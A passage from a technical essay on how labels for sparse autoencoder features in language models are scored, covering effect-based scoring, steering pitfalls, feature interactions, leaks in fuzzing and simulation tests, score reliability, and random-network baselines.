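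$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\ell \mid \text{text with intervention}) - \log p(\ell \mid \text{normal text})\big] .$$

If the scorer gives the label "reputation" a probability of 4% after the altered text and 1% after the normal text, that pair contributes $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to the score. A score of zero means the intervention made the label no easier to guess.

A strong enough intervention on a feature can make the model repeat one word forever, and any label naming that word would then score well. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed intervention strength. They define strength as the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. They adjust the intervention for each feature until it reaches the fixed strength.

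Labels written from features' effects scored higher for trained SAEs than for a random SAE or when shuffled among features, and scores were higher in later layers. These scores had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing scores of labels written from the same features' inputs. This suggests that some features that are hard to describe by their inputs are easier to describe by their effects. One example is the feature for words about reputation, whose input-based label had a detection score of only 0.6. The correlation doesn't mean that accurate input-based labels predict effects badly, because the two scores are for different labels.

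Holding the strength of the effect equal across features makes the comparison fair but hides how much each feature normally matters. A feature that barely affects ordinary text is activated more strongly until its effect equals that of the other features. A good score therefore means that a reader could name the change if the feature were activated that strongly, but the model may never do so on its own.

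### From steering to meaning

If raising a feature makes a model write about hair, it is tempting to conclude that the feature represents hair and that the model uses it when writing about hair. A simple case shows what can go wrong. Suppose later layers respond to a feature only when its activation $z$ is above 10, so that its effect on the logits for hair words is

$$\text{effect}(z) = \max(0,\ z - 10) ,$$

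and suppose its activation in ordinary text never exceeds 6. Pushing it to 30 adds 20 to those logits and fills the text with hair. Setting it to zero in ordinary text changes nothing, because it wasn't doing anything there.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example of how strong steering can mislead. A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model is active on the word "primary". Weak and moderate steering with this feature had no clear effect on a sentence about a woman, but strong steering produced "school school school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". The feature probably carries the identity of the current word to later layers, and "school" is a likely word after "primary". Someone who labelled the feature from the steered text alone might write "schools", which would be wrong about its inputs and misleading about its role.

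Arad and colleagues distinguish input features such as this one from output features, which change the text in a way people can describe. Their input score is the share of a feature's top activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction promotes most under vocabulary projection. Their output score measures how much raising the feature increases the rank and probability of those promoted tokens. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. A feature in layer 22 had scores of 0 and 0.81, and raising it by the right amount produced coherent sentences about hair. Features rarely scored high on both. Input features were mostly in the first half of the model and output features in the last third.

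Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective as the published results for SAEs in AxBench, a steering benchmark. Their best filter raised the score of their own features from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Asking the model for the concept in a prompt scored about 1.07 in both. The output score is useful for choosing features to steer with, but it can't establish a feature's normal role, because it comes from adding ten times the activation of the most active feature on the prompt. FADE's faithfulness measure has the same weakness, because it takes the best result over multipliers as large as 50.

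Other work also supports distinguishing between detecting a concept and controlling it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activations best match a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discarded features that hardly changed the output, then tested a range of steering strengths on the rest. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining features in layer 20 needed a higher strength than any tested, compared with 46% in layer 36.

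To test a claim about the feature's normal role, the tester should remove the feature from texts where it is active, and raise or lower it only to values that occur naturally. Someone who intends to push the feature beyond that range should test it at the values they plan to use.

### One feature, many effects

A label that states one effect assumes that the effect is much the same everywhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this by removing single features from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each and recording how all the logits changed. Scaling each set of changes to length 1 gives vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, whose average similarity is

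$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne k} v_i \cdot v_k .$$

If $C$ is close to 1, removing the feature pushes the output in the same direction every time. Hoang and colleagues examined features that help the model recall which country a city is in. Across three SAEs, only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough measurable effects had a single consistent direction. In about a fifth, the effects varied along a few directions, and most of the rest showed no clear pattern. These counts depend on the researchers' thresholds, and all three SAEs belong to one layer of one small model.

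A feature can have a describable role even if its effect on tokens is inconsistent. Hoang and colleagues also studied features that are active when the model copies a word or applies a rule from its prompt. Copying "apple" and copying "car" require different tokens, so a feature that helps with both can't always promote the same ones. Token change would average over these effects and might show almost none. The label "helps repeat the word that came next last time" could be faithful, but only a test that compares the output with the prompt would support it.

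### Many features at once

Locality, which requires each fuzzy rule to be mainly responsible for the output in its own region, did not carry over to labels that describe only inputs. It becomes relevant again once a label claims an effect. Let $g$ measure the output on some input, such as the lead of one answer over another. Let $g_{-i}$ be its value with feature $i$ set to zero, and $g_{-\text{all}}$ its value with every active feature set to zero. A natural adaptation, which is part of the proposal, is

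$$\text{locality}_i = \frac{g - g_{-i}}{g - g_{-\text{all}}} .$$

The limit on how many rules fire at once then becomes a count of the features needed to account for, say, 80% of the difference. If 60 active features contribute equally to a lead of 3 logits, each has a locality of 1/60, and removing one reduces the lead by only 0.05, which doesn't change the answer. Checking whether the answer changes is therefore too coarse a test for single features. Similarly small contributions may explain why *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that suppressing any one of eight selected features never changed an image classifier's prediction and only slightly reduced its evidence.

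Contributions may not add up so neatly. The table shows three ways in which features A and B could jointly produce an output.

| | Output with neither | A only | B only | Both | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When either feature A or feature B is enough to produce an output, removing only A wrongly suggests that A has no role. When both are needed, removing either one has the whole effect, so a tester could credit the same output to each. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that in a biological model, removing two related features together always had less effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. This resembles the case where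 both features are needed. It shows that the features' effects overlap, but it isn't evidence that one takes over when the other is removed.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the effects of features add up in language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets, and fitted a statistical model in which each feature contributes a fixed amount. Across 18 combinations of language model and behaviour, this model ranked new subsets with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Allowing for interactions between pairs of features raised the correlation to 0.996.

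The effects of steering were much less predictable. When they added combinations of 16 published steering features to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its performance on a set of exam questions, the sum of the features' individual effects had a rank correlation of 0.587 with the combined effect and left 64% of the variation unexplained. With pairs, the correlation was 0.779. Steering strength may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two experiments measured different behaviours. But removing only half of each feature's contribution also made the effects more additive in eight of the nine settings tested. Labels that describe single effects are therefore a better guide to the joint effect of active features in ordinary text than to the joint effect of steering several features strongly.

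In a task where the model had to learn arbitrary word pairings from its prompt, Hoang and colleagues removed nine features together, and accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activations left accuracy at 93.6% on average. This is strong evidence that the model uses the original set, but it doesn't show that all nine features are necessary.

A label based on a feature's inputs may not show that the feature works with others to shape the output. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, found 2,529 Gemma features that are more active the more a text resembles a story. Removing them together made the model's own writing less like a story, and the effect was larger than when random sets of the same size were removed. One of the features most closely associated with stories has the Neuronpedia label "punctuation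 and sentence endings", so someone searching the labels for storytelling would miss it. The label may still describe the feature's inputs accurately, and the experiment doesn't show how much this one feature contributes.

### Which uses need a claim about effects

One position, which Oikarinen and colleagues' NeuronEval follows, is that a label need only describe a feature's inputs. The label "legal language" can be accurate even if the feature has no effect on the output. A short phrase may also be unable to state a feature's effects, because they vary so much with context.

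Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the opposite position, that a faithful description must cover both what activates a feature and what the feature does. Their best argument is that people use labels to control models. Another argument, from the fuzzy tradition, is that readers draw inferences from words whatever the labeller intended. Someone who sees a feature labelled "deception" may assume that the model is deceiving them when the feature is active, or that switching it off will make the model honest, but a label based only on activating text supports neither inference.

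The two halves can go in separate fields, as Šekrst and Geld propose, with the second left blank until someone has tested it. Which half matters depends on how the label will be used.

| Use | What the label must get right | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or classifying texts | When the feature is active | Agreement, including hard negatives |
| Steering | The effect of the push in use | Raise the feature to that strength and check for side effects |
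| Removing a capability | The effect of removal, alone and with related features | Remove the whole set and compare with similar sets |
| Explaining one decision | Both halves, at the activation the feature had | Remove the feature, or swap its activation, in that context |

The AI-text detector that Dugan and colleagues built belongs in the first row, as does using features to find patterns in data. They cite work in which a feature for mentions of surprise or shock predicted engagement with news stories. That finding is about the stories and their readers, so it holds even if the language model never uses the feature.

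The Barclays monitor for AI agents belongs in the last row instead of the first if an auditor uses a label about passwords to conclude that the agent called a tool because of a password.

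## Does a high score depend on the label at all?

The designer of a fuzzy system can calculate that 5 degrees has a membership of 2/3 in the set LOW, but a label's fit to a learned feature has to be estimated with a test. Software chooses passages and turns them into test items, a language model answers questions about them, and a formula converts the answers into a score. A fault at any step can give a bad label a high score, or give the same label very different scores on different runs.

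### Counting marks

In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested how well a simple rule could make this decision without the label or the text. It used 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't.

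The number of marked tokens in a passage helps reveal whether it is activating. In an activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. A non-activating passage has no such tokens, so the software marks $n$ tokens in it, where $n$ is the average number of tokens with nonzero activation per activating passage, rounded up. If every activating passage had four active tokens, with activations of 10, 4, 2 and 1, each would have two marks, while every non-activating passage would have four. In the real runs, activating passages averaged 1.9 marks and non-activating passages averaged 3.6.

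Chen compared several rules with the language models that originally scored the runs, then repeated the comparison on 500 new features. The figures are balanced accuracies, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Rule or scorer | First 500 features | New 500 features |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that read the label | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| "Yes" unless the passage has exactly $n$ marks | 0.969 | 0.959 |
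| "Yes" if the passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked one in its run | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| "Yes" if the marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.913 |

The rule that scores 0.969 has a slightly unfair advantage because it needs $n$, which the software computes from activations that a scorer isn't given. The last two rules need only the marks. Chen devised them after seeing the first set of results, which could have made them look better than they are, but then stopped changing them and preregistered the test on the new features. They beat the language models on those features too. On 27 runs for a Gemma model, there was too little evidence to tell whether either rule beat the language models.

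Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. The reconstruction looks sound, because rerunning the public scoring software on all 2,030 stored runs in the study reproduced Chen's marks on every item and the stored order of items in every run.

A simple bound gives the most that any rule based on marks can achieve. Let $P_+(s)$ be the share of activating passages with mark pattern $s$, and $P_-(s)$ the share of non-activating ones. Then

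$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac12\left(1 + \frac12\sum_s \big|P_+(s) - P_-(s)\big|\right) .$$

Suppose 60% of activating passages have one mark, 30% have two and 10% have four, while all non-activating passages have four. The absolute differences between the two distributions sum to $0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.8$, so a rule that looks only at the number of marks can reach a score of 0.95. If both kinds of passage have the same mix of patterns, no rule that looks only at the marks can beat 0.5. Marking each non-activating passage in the pattern of an activating one therefore fixes the problem.

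Predictions that ignore the label can also score well on simulation tests. Neuronpedia cuts its stored GPT-2 passages around the feature's strongest activation, so 91.3% of the activating passages peak on the ninth of 17 tokens. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732. On OpenAI's top-and-random test sets for GPT-2 XL neurons, a predictor that uses only each passage's average activation scores 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. No real scorer has those averages, but the files list the five top passages first, and predicting 1 for every token in those passages and 0 elsewhere scores 0.227.

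Some credit for telling strong passages from weak ones is legitimate, since a good label should help with that. To show how much of a score comes from it, Chen splits the correlation in two:

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{v\,\hat v} .$$

Here $v$ is the share of the variation in activation that lies between passages, and $\hat v$ is the same share for the predictions. The correlation is $r_{\text{within}}$ within passages and $r_{\text{between}}$ between passage averages. The first term is zero for a label that only identifies the right passages.

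### Do the scorers use the leaks?

Even if a rule can match a scorer's score, the scorer may not have used that rule. Chen tested this by giving the non-activating passages the mark patterns of activating ones, which reduced the score of the rule based on $n$ from 0.969 to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, scored 0.861 when Chen reran it on the old items, and its score changed by only 0.001 on the new ones, so it evidently wasn't counting marks.

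The evidence on Gemini 2.0 Flash is less reassuring. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked than when it was marked. Llama's acceptance rate fell by only about four points on the same passages, which makes it less likely that the unmarked ones are just harder to judge.

The Llama result still doesn't show that the scorer used the label. It might have identified activating passages because their marked words are related, whatever the label says. The direct test is to give the scorer a label from a different feature. Chen did this for simulation, using new passages that avoid the position leak. These passages were 64-token stretches of web text, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. Nearly all of the 49 features had five activating and five random passages. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers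 instead of writing text.

| Scorer | Real label | Another feature's label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Jev's scores clearly depend on the label. It did better with the real label for 46 of the 49 features, and 0.285 of its 0.331 came from within passages.

Scoring higher than shuffled labels can show that a label carries some information, but not that it is accurate. For a feature that represents going back, even "movement" would score higher than another feature's label, such as "semicolons". A stricter control would substitute a broader label, or the label of a similar feature, and check whether the score falls.

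The leaks are a greater danger when someone trains a scorer on leaky data. Chen trained a small model on the stored Neuronpedia passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. With labels, it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. An identical model trained without labels scored 0.438, so the passages alone were enough to reach 83% of that performance. The version with labels fell to 0.193 on the new web passages.

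### What to report beside a score

Chen proposes that papers report each score next to that of the best label-free rule on the same items. If $S(\ell)$ is the score with the real label, $S(\ell')$ the score with a shuffled one, and $S_0$ the score of the best label-free rule, then the score counts as evidence about the label only if

$$S(\ell) > S_0 \quad\text{and}\quad S(\ell') \le S_0 .$$

The stored fuzzing scores fail because 0.838 is below 0.969. Jev's scores on the web passages meet both conditions, because the best single position for all features gave only 0.015, even though Chen picked it after seeing the activations.

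This standard seems right for deciding what to publish but too strict for judging a label. Llama's answers were almost equally accurate with the old marks and the new ones, yet its score meets the first condition only on the new items. A failure may therefore come from badly prepared items, and the useful response is to fix them and rescore the label.

The paper also recommends that testers cut passages at random positions, mark both kinds of passage in the same way, and report the within-passage part of a simulation score. They should also keep the special token that GPT-2 small expects at the start of a text, because leaving it out produces wrong activations, which make a fair test of the label impossible. When Chen left the token out, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.978 when it was there.

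None of this shows that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong, as Chen says. Jev ranked the features similarly on the stored passages and the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Its scores were higher on the stored passages, but a further experiment showed that this was because those passages were shorter, not because their peak was centred. The rankings haven't been shown to be right either. When Chen planted a position cue in half of the features, the test for harm to the ranking detected none in 200 trials. But the cue had barely changed the ranking, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch a serious reordering.

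### How far the pipeline moves a score

A score can depend on the label and still vary so much that one measurement means little. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, using SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B and aiming for about 250 features in each test. The researchers changed one part of the pipeline at a time: the corpus (four), the random draw of activating passages (five), the explainer (two) or the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases). They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation,

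$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} ,$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score across conditions. An ICC near 1 means that features keep their scores when the pipeline changes. By the usual convention, anything below 0.5 is poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the true value is close to it. Each cell gives Pythia first, then Apertus.

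| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The researchers also compared three SAE designs and estimated how much of the variation came from the design and how much from each part of the pipeline. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38%, and the SAE's design for 2%. Design accounted for 15% for detection on Apertus and at most 3% in every other case. A paper that compares two SAE designs using one corpus and one draw may therefore report differences that would disappear with a different corpus or draw.

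A feature can respond to one thing in encyclopedia articles and to another in computer code, so low agreement between corpora doesn't always mean the test is flawed. But the Pile and C4 are both general collections of text, and their lists of the top ten features by simulation score overlapped less than two random lists would.

The 50% share attributed to the draw may not apply to other pipelines. Across the five draws for Pythia, the average simulation score over some 240 features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. If the draw affected each feature separately, most of the effects would cancel out, and the average would move by only about 0.02. Something must have shifted all the features together, perhaps how that experiment chose or scored its passages.

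A single score can still be unstable in individual cases. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly identical labels, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking whether repeated runs produce similar labels is therefore no substitute for repeating the scoring. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends using at least several random draws and reporting the corpus, the number of passages, how the researchers chose them, and the exact explainer.

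### The same label in other words

The paraphrase test fits the criterion adapted from the logical view well, since that criterion requires equivalent wordings to get equal scores. Simulation and detection come close to meeting it, but fuzzing doesn't. For simulation and detection on Apertus, the ten highest-scoring features were also nearly the same whichever wording the scorer received.

Even an ICC of 0.86 leaves room for sizeable changes. Simulation scores on Pythia had a standard deviation of about 0.31 across features, so rewording alone moves a typical score by roughly

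$$0.31 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.86} \approx 0.12 .$$

If one label scores 0.60 and a rival scores 0.65, the difference could easily come from the phrasing. The true effect of phrasing may be larger than measured, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. The researchers acknowledge that a model may recognise its own rewordings as equivalent unusually easily.

The poor result for fuzzing is harder to interpret, because the ICC depends on how much features differ as well as on how much rewording matters. Suppose rewording moves scores by a standard deviation of 0.05. If the features have a standard deviation of 0.15, the ICC is $0.0225/(0.0225+0.0025) = 0.9$. If theirs is only 0.05, the ICC is 0.5. In this experiment, the average fuzzing scores on Pythia were between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 that guessing would give, so there was little difference between features to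 detect. The stored Neuronpedia runs average 0.838, where guessing would also give 0.5. The result is a good reason to distrust this version of fuzzing, but weaker evidence against fuzzing in general.

### A stable score can still be wrong

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests reliability, which means getting the same score again, and says that it doesn't test validity, which means measuring the right thing. The distinction matters for detection, which was the most reliable of the four scores overall but, in this version, would barely penalize a label for being too broad.

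The score is an AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of activating passages accepted against the share of non-activating ones accepted. The scorer answers only yes or no, so the curve has a single corner. If the scorer accepts a share $r$ of the activating passages and a share $f$ of the others,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{r + (1 - f)}{2} ,$$

which is just balanced accuracy, and so barely penalises broad labels for rare features.

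The test also used only ten random non-activating passages per feature, so for a rare feature it usually wouldn't detect that a label is twice as broad as it should be. A score can therefore stay stable partly because the test almost never includes passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Another way to check a score is to run the whole pipeline on something that shouldn't score well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. One version had the weights from before any training. Another replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, and another did the same but kept the trained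 token embeddings. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in many layers. The smaller models showed a clearer gap. Anthropic had earlier found a clear gap for single-layer networks, so the overlap seems to grow with model size.

In a control, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so the vectors for two occurrences of "Monday" had nothing in common. Scores were close to chance. This suggests that the labels of random networks describe the input tokens. A random network still receives the same starting vector for every "Monday", and its layers usually leave enough of that vector intact for an SAE to find it.

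Heap and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A feature that activates only on "Monday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to meaning more than to particular words. In random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way, but the fuzzing scores didn't reflect this difference.

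### Features held close to random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines which inputs activate the feature, and the decoder vector is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted kinds of SAE:

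- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder vectors stay at their random starting values.
- In the soft-frozen version, each decoder vector can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder vectors stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

For the label test, they took 200 features from each SAE for Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 of its top passages, then used the label to classify 50 activating passages and 50 random ones. With the BatchTopK design, the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 accuracy and the fully trained one averaged 0.90. They conclude that a good label score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

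The paper's claim that its baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. In the paper's own statistical comparisons, trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in 30 out of 30 cases, at picking out known concepts in 21 out of 30, and at targeted editing in 20 out of 30. The label test was run only once per SAE, so there is no comparable analysis of the difference between the scores of 0.88 and 0.90.

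The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $d_0$ is the random start and training can choose $u$ freely among the directions at right angles to it. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept. By choosing $u$ well, training can raise that to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a concept has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting vector, which is true, but a feature can learn a lot about a concept without getting that close.

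More importantly for labels, the encoder in the soft-frozen SAE is free to learn, and most labels describe when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. The frozen-encoder version is therefore the more relevant baseline. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, though that is still surprisingly many for random directions. This fits what Bolukbasi and colleagues saw in BERT, where the sentences furthest along a random direction usually had something in common.

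Data with known features allows a cleaner test of what an SAE has found. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time and some much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct vectors fairly well even when most of its features don't match the directions that produced them.

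### Can a label be true of a random feature?

A high score can depend on the label, even when the network is untrained. If a feature in a random network activates only on "Monday", the label "the word Monday" is a faithful description of its activations. Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE may be correctly describing the simple things a random network does, such as preserving the structure of its input. Their results, and those for the restricted SAEs, therefore bear mainly on whether a feature matters. A high label score is poor evidence that the model learned or uses the concept, but that is a separate question from whether the label correctly describes the inputs that activate the feature.

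Whether this fully answers the criticism depends on why the random features score so well. Their labels may be accurate, as the low entropies suggest for many features in random networks, or the tests may be so lenient that inaccurate labels pass too. Both studies used tests that rarely expose overly broad labels, and Korznikov and colleagues drew their non-activating passages at random. Testing the same labels on hard negatives would distinguish between these explanations. If the random features still scored as well, their labels would be faithful descriptions of unimportant features. If their scores fell while the trained features' scores didn't, the original test would be at fault.

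An accurate label on a feature the model didn't learn does no harm when the feature is used to classify documents. But it would mislead an auditor who takes it as evidence of what the model has learned, so an auditor should run a random baseline before drawing that conclusion.

### Scoring the feature without a label

Paulo and Belrose avoid some of these problems by leaving the label out. In their intruder test, a judge tries to pick out the one passage in five that doesn't activate the feature, so no explainer is needed and a poor description can't affect the score. Over 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of human judges, who were the researchers themselves. With human judges, one feature in three scored above 80% and one in seven below 30%.

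They also tried a cheaper method that uses a small embedding model. It measures whether a new passage $q$ is closer to the activating passages $e_i^+$ than to the non-activating ones $e_i^-$:

$$s(q) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q, e_i^+) - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q, e_i^-) .$$

If the feature responds to a clear theme, $s$ should be higher for passages that activate it. This score correlated with the human intruder scores at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for the language model's scores. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding model gives too much weight to the passage as a whole and too little to the token that activates the feature.

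The intruder test can replace label scores when the question is whether a feature has a recognisable pattern, for example in a comparison of two dictionaries. It can't judge a label. "Retreating armies", "movement" and "words for going back" would all leave a feature's intruder score unchanged. Its best use in labelling is to help find the source of a bad result:

| Intruder score | Label score | Likely explanation |
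|---|---|---|
| High | High | The feature has a pattern, and the label captures at least part of it |
| High | Low | The label or the scorer is at fault |
| Low | Low | The feature has no pattern that judges can see in a few passages |
| Low | High | The label points to something hard to spot unaided, or the test items leak the answer |

The two kinds of score often agree. The language model's intruder scores had a correlation of 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. The two kinds should still disagree on a fair number of features, and those features are worth examining more closely.

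A feature with a low intruder score can still have a useful label that describes its effects. For example, judges would probably fail to find the intruder for the feature that promotes words about reputation, even though its effect is easy to name.

A judge could also sometimes find the intruder from the highlights alone. Paulo and Belrose highlight the activating tokens in the four genuine passages and random tokens in the intruder. They match the number of highlights on average, but real activations often fall on neighbouring tokens, while random highlights are usually scattered. A rule like Chen's, which checks whether the highlights form one span, would show how often this is possible.
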